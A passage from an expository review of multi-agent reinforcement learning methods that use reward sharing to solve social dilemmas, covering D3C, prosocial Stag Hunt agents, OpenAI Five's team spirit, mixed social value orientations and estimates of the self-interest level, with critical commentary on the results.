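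Altruistic gradient adjustment did poorly in Kim and Sycara's version of Cleanup, although it had come first in Yang Li and colleagues' experiments. The two versions differed in the number of agents, their starting positions and the group objective, and Kim and Sycara averaged only four training runs. The methods' ranking evidently depends on such details, and neither paper establishes which method would do best in a new game.

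## D3C: agents that learn the matrix while they play

Gemp and colleagues' algorithm, D3C (decentralised, differentiable, dynamic compromise), lets agents search for weights while they learn to play, whereas fixed weights work only if somebody knows the game well enough to choose them. It appeared as a preprint in 2020 and as a conference paper in 2022. Each agent adjusts its own row of the mixing matrix. It starts almost selfish, keeping 99% of its loss and spreading the remaining 1% evenly over the other agents.

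A designer could set every weight to 1/n, which brings the price of anarchy down to 1 if the total loss has only one local minimum. But Gemp and colleagues wanted agents to keep their own objectives where these cause no trouble. They also wanted to avoid a central coordinator, who would have to ask for everyone's preferences again whenever they changed, and whose failure would stop the whole system.

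### The price of anarchy of a single step

D3C is designed to minimise the price of anarchy of the mixed game plus a penalty for changing the losses. The penalty for agent i is −ν log A_ii, where the constant ν sets its strength. With ν = 1, the penalty is 0.01 for an agent that keeps 99% of its loss, 0.69 for one that keeps half and 2.3 for one that keeps a tenth.

The penalty is easy to compute, but computing the price of anarchy requires finding the worst equilibrium and the lowest possible total loss, which is infeasible in most large games. Gemp and colleagues therefore define a local price of anarchy, which is the price of anarchy in a restricted game where each agent can choose only strategies between its current one and the one its next gradient step would reach.

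In the continuous dilemma, suppose two selfish agents both cooperate at level 0.25, so each has a loss of 0.0625 + 0.5625 = 0.625. A gradient step with a learning rate of 0.01 takes both of them to 0.245. Each agent's own move lowers its loss, but the other's move raises it by more, so both losses rise to 0.630. In the miniature game, each agent does better by taking the step whatever the other does, so both take it at equilibrium, although their total loss is lowest if both stay at the start. The local price of anarchy is therefore 0.630/0.625, or about 1.008. If both agents had started at 0.75, the step would have lowered both losses and the local price of anarchy would have been 1.

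To turn this into something that each agent can compute alone, Gemp and colleagues use the smoothness argument from the worst-case theorems. For very small steps, a shorter argument gives the same result:

1. Each agent's own move lowers its own mixed loss, so the equilibrium of the miniature game is at the end of the step.
2. The total changes at a nearly constant rate along such a short path, so it is lowest at one of the two ends. If the total falls, the local price of anarchy is 1. If it rises, the local price is the total after the step divided by the total before it.
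3. That ratio cannot exceed the largest ratio for any single agent, meaning the agent's mixed loss after the step divided by its mixed loss before.

Each agent therefore needs to watch only its own mixed loss. Its share of the bound is

ρ_i = 1 + Δt × max(0, rate of change of log f_i^A + a small margin),

where Δt is the step size. The margin comes from the smoothness argument and depends on the slope of the agent's loss. In the experiments, Gemp and colleagues replace it with a constant, ε.

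The bound is exact in the example, where both agents' losses rise equally, but it can be loose. If one agent's mixed loss rises from 1 to 1.1 while another's falls from 2 to 1.5, the total falls and the local price of anarchy is 1, but the bound is 1.1. D3C therefore reacts when any agent's mixed loss rises, even if the total falls. Gemp and colleagues prove that the bound is exact for one game and do not expect it to be tight in general. They also derive a version for minimising the largest individual loss instead of the total.

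### When an agent changes its weights

The logarithm in the bound requires positive losses, and adding a constant to every loss changes the result. Gemp and colleagues therefore drop it and let each agent adjust its row in the direction that most reduces

max(0, rate of change of f_i^A + ε).

With ε = 0, an agent keeps its weights while its mixed loss is falling, because the expression is already zero. If its mixed loss is rising, the agent changes its weights to slow the rise. Gemp and colleagues call this "Improve-Stay, Suffer-Shift", after Win-Stay, Lose-Shift. In that strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player repeats an action that went well and switches after one that went badly. D3C responds to trends in the loss instead of single outcomes.

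In the example with both agents at 0.25, each agent's loss rises at a rate of 0.5. If agent 1 assigns a tenth of its loss to agent 2, its mixed loss rises at only 0.27. Part of the reduction arises simply because agent 1's objective now contains only 90% of its rising loss. The rest comes from a change in behaviour, since agent 2's objective now includes the other 10% and agent 2 therefore withdraws its cooperation more slowly. The rule thus leads each agent to assign more of its loss to the other.

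Agents judge the weights by their mixed losses, even though an agent can lower its mixed loss just by shifting part of it to someone else. Gemp and colleagues also tried using the original losses. That worked in the two-player dilemma but failed to reduce the price of anarchy with three, five or ten players, so they abandoned it.

The constant ε is more important than the word "margin" suggests. With ε = 0, the weights stop changing once the strategies settle, even if the outcome is bad. Two selfish agents that have already settled on zero cooperation would therefore stay there. Agents that start at a cooperation level of 0.25 would also stop too early. If both pass on a share a of their losses, both move toward a cooperation level of a. While a is below their current level, they cooperate less, their losses rise, and they increase a. Once a reaches their current level, the losses stop rising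 and a stops increasing. If the agents learn in very small steps, they therefore never cooperate at a level above 0.25, although 0.5 would be best. With a positive ε, the weights keep changing after the losses stop rising, and in this game they do so until a reaches 0.5.

### Trying out random weights

Computing the exact direction requires each agent to know how its loss depends on everyone's strategy and how the others will update theirs. In reinforcement learning, agents see only the rewards they receive. For this case, Gemp and colleagues have each agent experiment with its weights:

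1. The agent multiplies its weights by random factors close to 1 and rescales them to add up to one.
2. It keeps the altered weights for a trial of random length, between 5 and 10 training steps in most of the experiments. During the trial, all agents broadcast their rewards, and each updates its strategy using the mixed rewards.
3. It compares its average return (the reward it collects over an episode) with its average in the previous trial.
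4. If the return fell, the agent moves its original weights in the opposite direction from the random change, by an amount that depends on the size of the fall. Otherwise it goes back to the original weights. Then it starts a new trial.

These steps describe the rule with ε = 0. The method needs little communication, because each agent shares one number per move instead of all its neural network's parameters. But the signal is noisy, because all the agents run their own trials at the same time while still learning to play. A return can therefore fall for reasons unrelated to the weights being tested.

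### Braess's paradox

Gemp and colleagues first tested the exact version on a road network in which an extra road makes everyone's journey longer. Four drivers travel from S to E, either through A or through B. The roads from S to A and from B to E take 10 minutes multiplied by the number of drivers using them. The roads from A to E and from S to B always take 45 minutes. With two drivers on each route, every trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

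A new road from A to B, which takes no time, lets drivers use both of the roads that can become congested and neither of the slow ones. Even with all four drivers on it, a congested road takes only 40 minutes, less than the 45 of a slow road. Taking the shortcut is therefore a dominant strategy, so all four drivers take it and each needs 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. The price of anarchy is 80/65, or about 1.23.

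The weights needed to prevent this are large. When the drivers are split evenly over the two old routes, a driver who switches to the shortcut saves 15 minutes but delays two others by 10 minutes each. The even split is therefore an equilibrium only if each driver gives the others a relative weight of at least 15/20 = 3/4. Under equal sharing, this means each driver can keep at most 31% of its own loss.

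In 1,000 runs, the drivers started with random probabilities of taking each route and adjusted them by learning. Without the new road, selfish learners and D3C both approached a price of anarchy of 1, so D3C did no harm where there was no dilemma. With the new road, selfish learners converged to an 80-minute commute, while D3C brought the average commute close to the optimum.

D3C also gave shorter average commutes than selfish learning on 1,000 randomly generated networks. Gemp and colleagues generated them so that the shortcut was always dominant and always made the group worse off. D3C can therefore cope with many versions of the paradox, but all the versions tested had four drivers and the same road layout.

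### The ten-player dilemma

In the n-player version of the continuous dilemma, each player's loss is n − 1 if all are selfish and (n − 1)²/n at the best outcome. The price of anarchy is therefore n/(n − 1), which is 2 for two players and 10/9 for ten.

D3C reached a price of anarchy of 1 in both cases, and the agents' strategies converged to the single best combination. The spread across 1,000 runs was too small to see on the graph of the price of anarchy. In a two-player run that Gemp and colleagues show in detail, both agents start by minimising their own losses and end up minimising the average of their two losses.

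With ten players there was little to gain, since the best outcome lowers each player's loss only from 9 to 8.1. Gemp and colleagues also report a second ten-player test as harder, with a price of anarchy of 10, but the correct value is 10/9, the same as in the first test. The second test changes a constant c, the level of cooperation that each player wants from the others, from 1 to 1/9, and they give the price of anarchy as n/(c(n − 1)). The formula takes the selfish total to be n(n − 1)c, but the losses are squares, so the total should be n(n − 1)c², and c then cancels. The second test is therefore another success with different numbers, but not a harder case.

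### A predator and two prey

Trust-Your-Brother is the simplest of the reinforcement-learning tests. A predator chases two prey around a table on a ring of six squares. A prey loses 1 point whenever the predator is next to it after a move, and 0.01 points for trying to move. The two prey start side by side, with the predator close to one of them. The prey near the predator can escape only if the other prey moves out of its way at the same moment, which the other has no selfish reason to do.

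Each prey is the one in danger in half of the episodes, so both benefit if both learn to make room. The median return of agents trained with D3C, over 1,000 runs, approached the highest possible, and the agents shifted weight from their own reward to the other's. Gemp and colleagues set ε to 0 here, so the experiment directly tests the rule that agents change their weights only after a fall in return. The dilemma is also easy, because a prey that makes room loses a hundredth of what it can save the other, so a small relative weight should be enough.

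### Coins and its relapses

In the standard version of Coins, two agents move around a grid of 25 squares for 500 steps. An agent gets 1 point for collecting any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. An agent therefore has a reason to leave the other's coins alone once it weights the other's reward more than half as much as its own, which corresponds to keeping less than two thirds of its own reward.

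Across ten training runs, D3C agents came close to the total return of agents trained on the sum of both rewards. But in the run that Gemp and colleagues show in detail, the agents learned to cooperate, went back to taking each other's coins for a while, and then learned to cooperate again. During the lapse, both agents' weights shifted back towards selfishness. Gemp and colleagues saw such oscillations under various settings of the algorithm.

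One possible cause is the published value of ε, which is 100 for Coins and the two apple games below. With this value, the rule would leave the weights unchanged only if an agent's return improved by more than 100 points per training step, which is hardly possible in Coins. In practice, every trial changes the weights, and its result barely affects the size of the change. If an agent's average return falls by 10 points over a trial of ten steps, the factor that determines the size of the update is 101 instead of 100. Since the direction of each trial is random, the weights mostly drift at random.

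Random changes in the weights could even look like learning. The agents begin with only 1% of their weight on the other's reward, close to the lowest value the algorithm allows, so random changes would tend to make them less selfish at first and occasionally make them selfish again later. Agents whose weights changed purely at random would have been a useful comparison, but Gemp and colleagues compare D3C only with selfish agents, fully cooperative ones and an earlier method based on imitation.

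There is some evidence that the weights did respond to events. When one agent's weights moved towards or away from selfishness, its partner's tended to move the same way, with correlations between 0.19 and 0.34 (p = 0.018 in a test against resampled data). Gemp and colleagues interpret this pattern as reciprocity, but it could also arise if both agents were just reacting to the same fall in returns.

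### Apples

In this experiment, five agents play Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only if someone cleans a river. Agents trained directly on the total reward always settled into fixed roles, with three eating apples and two cleaning without any reward of their own. D3C achieved a higher total reward than selfish learning and also raised individual rewards. Its agents took turns cleaning and eating, and all of them earned some reward.

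The evidence for turn-taking comes from curves of each agent's average return in three of the ten runs, chosen at random. These curves can show that no agent remained a cleaner throughout training, but not whether agents swapped roles within an episode or only as their strategies changed over many episodes.

A smaller version of Cleanup was a poor test of D3C. Its designers had used it to show the benefits of LIO, a method in which agents learn when to reward each other, and had found that ordinary selfish learners did badly in it. But Gemp and colleagues' own selfish learners did well, so D3C's near-optimal result there is little evidence for the method.

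In HarvestPatch, apples grow in separate patches, and a patch dies if the agents pick too many of its apples. D3C improved on selfish learning, but only slowly. Slow improvement is expected if most changes to the weights are random, though the game may simply be harder to learn.

### Teams and unequal outcomes

Sometimes the lowest total loss is the wrong goal. In Gemp and colleagues' simulated election, candidates of the same party can damage each other with negative advertising, so each party faces a prisoner's dilemma of its own, while the contest between the parties is zero-sum. A sensible outcome would end the infighting but preserve the contest. After 1,000 steps of D3C, the matrix was close to two blocks:

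| | In candidate 1's objective | In candidate 2's objective | In candidate 3's objective | In candidate 4's objective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of candidate 1 (party A) | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Loss of candidate 2 (party A) | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Loss of candidate 3 (party B) | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Loss of candidate 4 (party B) | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

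Each candidate has a relative weight of about 1 towards its running mate and less than 0.1 towards each opponent. Nobody told the agents who belonged to which party. A single weight for the whole group could not have produced this result, which is a good argument for learning a full matrix. The simulation doesn't show whether the teams would last. If the candidates started with the same weights as agents in the other experiments, their weights on opponents' losses had already grown more than tenfold and might have kept growing.

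In the other example, the losses are x1² and x2² − 1.1x1². Agents that minimise the total loss increase x1 without limit, so agent 1's loss also grows without limit. D3C stopped at losses of 1.079 and −1.162. Agent 1's weight on agent 2's loss, relative to the weight on its own, had settled near 10/11, the value at which its mixed loss no longer depends on x1.

Gemp and colleagues describe this as implicit inequity aversion. D3C avoided the unlimited sacrifice, but the compromise isn't attractive. Both losses would have been 0 if both agents had remained selfish, so agent 1 gave up 1.08 for a group gain of 0.08.

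### Other goals for the group

Kwon and colleagues asked whether D3C could steer a group towards goals other than the lowest total loss. The agents still mix their original losses, but the algorithm evaluates the weights by a different group goal. In the continuous dilemma, budget balance makes half of the possible targets unreachable, as explained in an earlier section.

They also varied the penalty for changing the losses. In the continuous dilemma, a stronger penalty harmed both the agents' own interests and the group's goal, because it kept agents close to selfish play, where everyone's loss is high.

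For a more realistic case, they returned to the four drivers and tried four goals: a short total commute, equal commutes, both of these together, and low carbon emissions. For the last goal they imagined one tree on each of the old routes and two on the shortcut, with each tree cancelling the emissions of one car on its route. Emissions are then zero if one driver takes each old route and two take the shortcut. Working out three of the possible splits shows how the goals relate:

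| Drivers through A, through B, on the shortcut | Commutes in minutes | Average | Inequality (sum of differences from the average) | Emissions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2, 2, 0 | 65, 65, 65, 65 | 65 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 2 | 75, 75, 60, 60 | 67.5 | 30 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 4 | 80, 80, 80, 80 | 80 | 0 | 2 |

Over ten runs for each goal, D3C generally did best on the goal it was pursuing. When it pursued equality or low emissions alone, commutes became longer. Judging from the table, equality is a poor goal by itself because it doesn't distinguish between everyone commuting for 65 minutes and everyone commuting for 80.

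The exception was the total commute, which was shorter for agents pursuing both a short commute and equality than for agents pursuing a short commute alone. Kwon and colleagues suggest that the equality term helps the algorithm find the optimum. This is plausible here because the best split is also perfectly equal. In a network where the shortest total commute required some drivers to take a slow road, the same term would pull the group away from that optimum.

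### Strangers in Clean Up

Kwon and colleagues also tested D3C in the seven-agent version of Cleanup from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent games and test scenarios. They compared total reward, equality, and the sum of the two as group goals. With the combined goal, D3C agents collected about as much reward as agents trained directly on total reward and divided it far more equally.

When the only goal was total reward, D3C's original purpose, the group harvested apples inefficiently, whereas Gemp and colleagues got a good result in the five-agent game. The two experiments differ in the number of agents, the version of the game and the learning algorithm, and Kwon and colleagues used only three training runs per goal. Still, their result suggests that D3C's success in Cleanup may depend on the set-up.

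The trained agents then played test scenarios with bots they had not encountered before. Some bots always helped, some free-rode, some took turns cleaning, and others cleaned only if their partners did. D3C agents trained on the combined goal earned the highest average reward across the scenarios. They also beat agents trained directly in the scenarios, whose scores Kwon and colleagues had intended as an upper limit. Those agents had presumably not finished learning, so their scores are a weak benchmark.

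Kwon and colleagues suspect that the combined goal did well because agents trained on it learned to take turns. An agent that has only ever cleaned, or only ever eaten, is of little use in a group that already has enough cleaners or eaters. The researchers also mention that reward sharing may produce a wider variety of partners during training. Their experiment can't separate the two explanations.

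### What D3C does not guarantee

Budget balance is the only property that Gemp and colleagues guarantee. They offer weaker support for the rest of what a group might want:

- **A good total.** D3C reduces a bound on the price of anarchy along the agents' own path. It can't see better outcomes elsewhere, so it can settle in a local optimum.
- **Willing participants.** Agents start out almost selfish and change their weights only if the rule calls for it, and in the symmetrical test games they ended up better off. But they can't refuse a loss that another agent passes to them.
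- **An equilibrium.** The convergence proof described in the previous section covers only a narrow class of games.

Every agent must also honestly broadcast its rewards to all the others. The matrix has n² weights for n agents, so a thousand agents would need a million weights. Gemp and colleagues suggest that agents in large groups could share rewards with a few randomly chosen others at a time, but they did not test this.

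Willis and colleagues make two criticisms. The first is that D3C weighs the group's loss against a penalty on sharing, and so may not reach the best total. They cite the reinforcement-learning experiments, where D3C did earn less than fully cooperative agents, but the penalty is an unlikely cause. According to the D3C paper's main text, Gemp and colleagues set it to zero in every experiment except Coins, where it was tiny. Noisy updates and the local search seem more likely causes.

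The other criticism is that even reaching the goal, a price of anarchy of 1, doesn't guarantee the best outcome. Suppose two players each get a point if they choose the same action and nothing otherwise. If neither randomises, every equilibrium is optimal and the price of anarchy is 1, but players who can't communicate may choose different actions. Willis and colleagues' linear program avoids this problem by making the best outcome dominant, but it needs a complete table of payoffs, which nobody has for a game like Cleanup.

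D3C also doesn't show how much sharing a game requires. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* makes this point about reward-transfer methods in general. In Coins, for example, agents could keep up to two thirds of their rewards and still cooperate, but nothing in D3C leads them to that share when the penalty is close to zero.

Independent replications are hard to find. The experiments by Kwon and colleagues come closest, but those colleagues include Gemp and one other member of the original team. Researchers still cite the algorithm, most recently in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), which looks for cooperation among agents that cannot observe one another's rewards. D3C could not run there because each agent needs the others' rewards to compute its own objective.

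## Reinforcement-learning experiments with weights set in advance

In many experiments the designer chooses the weights and the agents only learn to play. This makes the effect of the weights easier to isolate than in D3C, because the designer can train a group at each setting and compare the groups' original rewards. However, the weights affect both which behaviour is best for an agent and how hard that behaviour is to learn, which complicates the comparison.

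### Prosocial agents in Stag Hunts

Selfish agents in a Stag Hunt can sustain cooperation, but they often fail to reach it. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, tested whether an agent does better if it gives weight to its partner's reward, even when the partner is selfish. Each agent maximises 1 − α times its own reward plus α times its partner's. The experiments used α = 0 and α = 1/2, which correspond to r = 0 and r = 1.

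In Peysakhovich and Lerer's simplest game, two agents who hunt together get 2 points each, an agent who forages always gets 1, and an agent who hunts alone gets a lower reward, g. With g = −2, a selfish agent should hunt only if it thinks the probability that its partner will hunt is at least 3/4. With r = 1, the required probability drops to 3/8, and for every g it is half the selfish value. They prove more generally that joint hunting has a larger basin of attraction when either agent is more prosocial.

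Equal concern doesn't guarantee joint hunting. An agent that hunts alone loses 3 points and its foraging partner gains nothing, so two agents with r = 1 who expect each other to forage will keep foraging. In simulations with gradient learners, however, prosocial agents reached joint hunting more often than selfish ones, and making one agent prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial. An owner who controls only one agent can therefore gain by making it prosocial, as in the earlier Stag Hunt example.

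A single prosocial agent had less influence in some larger groups. It made little difference when every agent played with every other, but when five agents played on a star-shaped network, making the central one prosocial greatly increased the chance that everyone would hunt. Peysakhovich and Lerer also tried a game in which five players choose how hard to work on a project whose success depends on whoever works least. Coordination stayed poor even when all five were prosocial, because a player who works harder than the laziest one lowers its own payoff without helping the others.

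They then moved to gridworlds, where agents move on a small grid and learn from images of it. In one game, picking a young plant gives 1 point to the picker, while picking a mature plant gives 2 points to both agents. A single prosocial agent helped in this game, because agents that move at random often pick mature plants by accident and learn that waiting earns more points. A single prosocial agent helped little in a gridworld Stag Hunt where the stag chases the nearest agent. The chased agent usually met the stag alone, was hurt, and learned to avoid it before the pair had hunted together.

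Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that, even in a Stag Hunt, an agent does better to be selfish if its partner won't adapt.

### Team spirit in Dota 2

OpenAI changed the weights on a schedule when it trained OpenAI Five, a system for the video game Dota 2, in which two teams of five heroes fight each other. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), each hero received 1 − τ times its own reward plus τ times its team's average. OpenAI called τ the "team spirit". It also subtracted the enemy team's average from every hero's reward, which put a weight of −0.2 on each enemy. The weights were therefore as follows:

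| Team spirit τ | Weight on own reward | Weight on each teammate's | r towards a teammate | r towards an enemy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.08 | −0.26 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.44 | −0.56 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 | −1 |

OpenAI raised τ from 0.3 to 1 during training. At the start, each hero's spite towards an enemy was more than three times as strong as its altruism towards a teammate.

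The full matrix breaks budget balance, since each row sums to zero. A hero's reward has a total weight of 1 in its own team's objectives and −1 in the enemy's. In *Dota Reward Function*, an earlier description from 2018, dfarhi explains that the enemy's rewards were deliberately subtracted to prevent the teams from finding situations that benefit both. At that time, τ rose from 0.2 to 0.97.

OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, in both games of a match in April 2019, but this is weak evidence for the schedule because OpenAI tested team spirit separately only in early training. Agents with τ = 0 were the fastest to reach skill ratings below 125, and those with τ = 0.5 were the fastest to reach 150 and 175. The version that beat OG had a rating of 254. OpenAI expected τ = 1 to be best late in training but did not test this. When it trained a second system, Rerun, it raised τ only to 0.8.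 This gave a relative weight of 0.44 towards teammates, which was enough for Rerun to reach OpenAI Five's level before the planned increase to τ = 1.

The heroes' rewards overlapped more than that figure suggests, because all five received the rewards for winning and for destroying buildings regardless of team spirit. OpenAI also tried choosing τ at random for each game and letting the agents see its value, but soon stopped because it did not seem to help.

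### Credit assignment and idle agents

OpenAI started with a low team spirit to simplify credit assignment, the problem of working out which action led to a reward. If a hero's reward rises because a teammate won a fight elsewhere, the learning algorithm reinforces whatever the hero was doing at the time. These errors average out only over many games.

Larger weights on other agents' rewards make it harder for an agent to learn the effect of its own actions. Suppose that n agents' rewards are independent and have equal variance, and that an agent's action affects only its own reward. If the agent gives each other agent's reward r times the weight it gives its own, the variance of its objective is multiplied by 1 + (n − 1)r². It then needs that many times as much experience to detect the effect of its action. For a team of five, ignoring the enemies' rewards, the factor is 1.02 at τ = 0.3,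 1.8 at τ = 0.8 and 5 at τ = 1, where the agent weights all five rewards equally. Most of the increase therefore occurs between τ = 0.8 and τ = 1.

The calculation leaves out the benefit of sharing. An agent in Cleanup gets no reward for cleaning the river, so to learn that cleaning is useful, it needs some weight on the rewards others get from collecting apples. But a higher weight adds more noise.

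Shared rewards can also make agents idle, which researchers call the lazy agent problem. Once some agents have learned a task, the others receive the reward whether or not they contribute. An unskilled agent may even lower the reward by getting in the way, and so learn to do nothing.

Some methods keep the shared reward and change how agents learn from it. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of nine gridworlds for testing such methods, includes two. Value decomposition networks estimate the team's future reward as a sum with one term for each agent. Multi-agent PPO uses a central estimate of future reward during training. Both need more central coordination than lowering the weights does.

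### Uniform and mixed populations

McKee and colleagues tested whether agents should all have the same attitude toward others' rewards. Their agents pursue a target angle, as described in the first section, instead of using linear weights. At 0° the target is for the agent to get all the reward, at 45° it is for rewards to be equal, and at 90° it is for the others to get everything.

They trained populations of 30 agents, five of which played at a time. In each of two games, HarvestPatch and Cleanup, they trained 12 populations with a single target angle and 80 in which the angles varied around an average. The table gives the average total reward and an equality score, which is 1 when all agents earn the same and 0 when one agent gets everything.

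| Population | HarvestPatch: reward | Equality | Cleanup: reward | Equality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All at 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All at 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All at 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The populations at 90° earned a lot of reward but divided it very unequally. Most agents worked for the others, while a few specialised in collecting the reward. The populations at 45° earned almost nothing in Cleanup, perhaps because agents who want equal rewards can be satisfied when everyone earns equally little.

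Mixed populations had a higher median reward per agent than uniform ones, at 27.8 against 15.8 in HarvestPatch and 14.4 against 4.2 in Cleanup. McKee and colleagues attribute this to diversity, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of diversity. They trained no uniform populations at 60° or 75°, so the best mixed populations may have done well because 75° is a better target than 90°. At 45°, where they trained both kinds, mixing made little difference to the total reward. Comparing the mixed populations with each other gives better evidence. In HarvestPatch, a wider spread of angles went with a higher median reward when the average angle was high (p = 0.03). They found no such effect in Cleanup (p = 0.30).

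A follow-up, *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023), found that agents with different orientations learn meaningfully different strategies. This could help training, since practice with varied partners is a promising way to prepare an agent for unfamiliar ones.

*The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* (Radke, Larson and Brecht, 2022) instead uses linear weights to divide each agent's concern among its own reward, its team's average and the whole population's average. For example, if six agents form three pairs and these weights are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, each agent has r = 0.63 towards its teammate and r = 0.06 towards everyone else. Some populations whose agents kept part of their concern for themselves or their teams earned over 30% more than populations whose agents had equal concern for all. Equal concern already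 points agents towards the highest total reward, so this gain must come from easier learning or coordination.

Radke and colleagues also report that agents learned to cooperate in some repeated prisoner's dilemmas where their calculations favoured defection. An error in their formula may explain part of this. The formula omits a factor of (b + c)/2 from the team's term, where c is the cost of cooperating and b the benefit to the other agent, so doubling all the payoffs can change whether it favours cooperation. With b = 5, c = 1, an even chance of meeting a teammate, and no weight on the whole population, the published formula favours cooperation only if the weight on an agent's own reward is at most 1/7. Restoring the missing factor raises that limit to 1/3.

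### Estimating the self-interest level by training

Most of these experiments compare a few weight settings. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis et al. (2025) instead used training to search for the self-interest level, the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep while the group still cooperates.

The experiments used three games from the Melting Pot collection. Commons Harvest is a seven-agent apple-picking game much like HarvestPatch. Clean Up is the seven-agent version of the river-cleaning game. In Externality Mushrooms, five agents eat mushrooms that reward different combinations of players.

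The training had two stages:

1. **Adding players.** One agent learned the game alone, and the researchers then added others until the game was full. The agents kept all of their own rewards, so they had every reason to become selfish.
2. **Adding sharing.** The same agents continued training while the researchers increased the sharing in nine steps. The relative weights were 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.33, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.75 and 1. With seven agents, the share each one kept fell from 0.77 to 0.14.

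The test is demanding because the agents start out selfish. If they still learn to cooperate, a selfish equilibrium is probably no longer preventing them from doing so. Each step lasted 9,000 episodes, or 18 million moves, and the researchers repeated the procedure with five random seeds. Each agent had its own neural network, so agents could take on different roles.

To choose the self-interest level, the researchers found the share with the highest average total reward and compared the other shares with it using Dunnett's test, a method for comparing several groups with one reference group. The level is the largest share whose result was not significantly worse, with a p-value threshold of 0.1. These are the results near the estimated levels, with standard deviations in brackets:

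| Share kept | r | Commons Harvest: total reward | Clean Up: total reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.46 | 0.20 | 208 (231) | – |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 295 (171) | 3,646 (416) |
| 0.29 | 0.40 | 540 (45) | 4,173 (374) |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 510 (48) | 4,613 (439) |
| 0.22 | 0.60 | 524 (30) | 4,289 (674) |
| 0.18 | 0.75 | – | 4,313 (504) |

**Commons Harvest.** In the first stage, groups of two to four agents managed the apples well with all five seeds. Groups of five to seven picked every patch bare, because each agent got the whole benefit of an extra apple but bore only a small part of the resulting harm. Sharing reversed this, with the average total rising from 295 to 540 when the share kept fell from 0.33 to 0.29. The much smaller standard deviation shows that all five groups had recovered. The estimated level is therefore between 0.29 and 0.33, about twice the share that agents keep under equal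 concern.

In Clean Up, the change was more gradual, and the estimated level is between 0.25 and 0.29. In a recording made before sharing, three agents cleaned the river at the start but left as soon as apples appeared. After training with sharing, one of them cleaned full-time and picked no apples, so its reward came from its share of the others' rewards.

The Clean Up estimate depends on the significance threshold. The p-value for a share of 0.29 was 0.06, so the usual threshold of 0.05 would have raised the estimated level to at least 0.29. With only five seeds, the test can also miss real differences.

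The agents had also trained for longer at each successive step, so some of the recovery in Commons Harvest at 0.29 might be a delayed response to earlier sharing, especially since agents learn slowly near a threshold. Training a separate group for each share, all from the same selfish starting point and for the same time, would settle this.

Willis's team trained new groups from agents that had only played alone. Without sharing, these groups did not learn to cooperate. They did best at the estimated self-interest level, better than with equal concern. They also learned to cooperate when their self-interest was slightly above that level, but more slowly. The estimated level is therefore a cautious recommendation for agents that may already be selfish, and new agents may need less sharing.

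Credit assignment plausibly explains why equal concern did worse. By the calculation above, agents in a group of seven need about twice as much experience at r = 0.4 as selfish agents do, and seven times as much at r = 1. Willis's team offers the same explanation but did not test it separately.

### A game that was not a dilemma

Sharing did not help in Externality Mushrooms. A red mushroom gives 1 point to the agent that eats it, and a green one gives 2 points divided among all five agents. Blue mushrooms give 3 points divided among the other four agents, and orange ones destroy red mushrooms. An agent that eats a green mushroom earns only 0.4 points, so eating green looks like a sacrifice.

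But eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow. When an agent eats green mushrooms, the others eat more green mushrooms later, and the agent gets a share each time. If all five ate green mushrooms at the same rate, each would earn 2 points for every mushroom it ate, compared with 1 for red. Willis's team found that eating green mushrooms is the better strategy even for selfish agents.

Agents that started in the full group missed this because the benefit arrives long after the mushroom is eaten. Agents that started alone took to eating green mushrooms at once, since a single player gets both points, and they kept doing so as others joined. A designer who had trained only full groups might have mistaken this learning problem for a conflict of interest.

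To check which games were dilemmas, the researchers chose one trained strategy to represent cooperation and another to represent defection, and ran 225 episodes for every possible number of cooperators. Commons Harvest and Clean Up met the definition of a dilemma. Externality Mushrooms did not, because total reward was highest with one defector and agents generally did better by cooperating.

### How far gridworld results reach

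A gridworld experiment can show that a particular kind of learner can reach cooperation with the given weights, which an equilibrium calculation cannot establish. If the agents do not cooperate, it is unclear whether the weights are too small or the agents failed to learn.

The failure can be large, as in Commons Harvest, where a single agent trained alone collected more apples than any group of seven. Willis's team points out that agents with equal concern would have done better if six had stood in a corner while the seventh used the solo strategy. The researchers therefore count a group as fully cooperative when it matches the best group they trained, which may be far from the best possible. A better learning algorithm could change the estimated level without any change to the game.

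The check for a dilemma is similarly limited because it compares only two of a vast number of strategies. The agents also have equal abilities and start in random places, so these experiments leave out the unequal stakes that make reward sharing hard to agree on.

Faster simulations would at least allow more seeds. Guo and colleagues report that training in SocialJax is at least 50 times faster than with Melting Pot's standard software. They include the same sharing rule at relative weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. A weight of 1/2 is exactly the threshold in the standard version of Coins, so a poor result at that weight in Coins would be weak evidence about sharing in general.

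### Selfish learners among utilitarians

A designer may control only some of the agents. In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) had 16 learners with different objectives play a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the running example. In each of 30,000 episodes, every agent saw the others' last moves and chose a partner, and each pair then played once.

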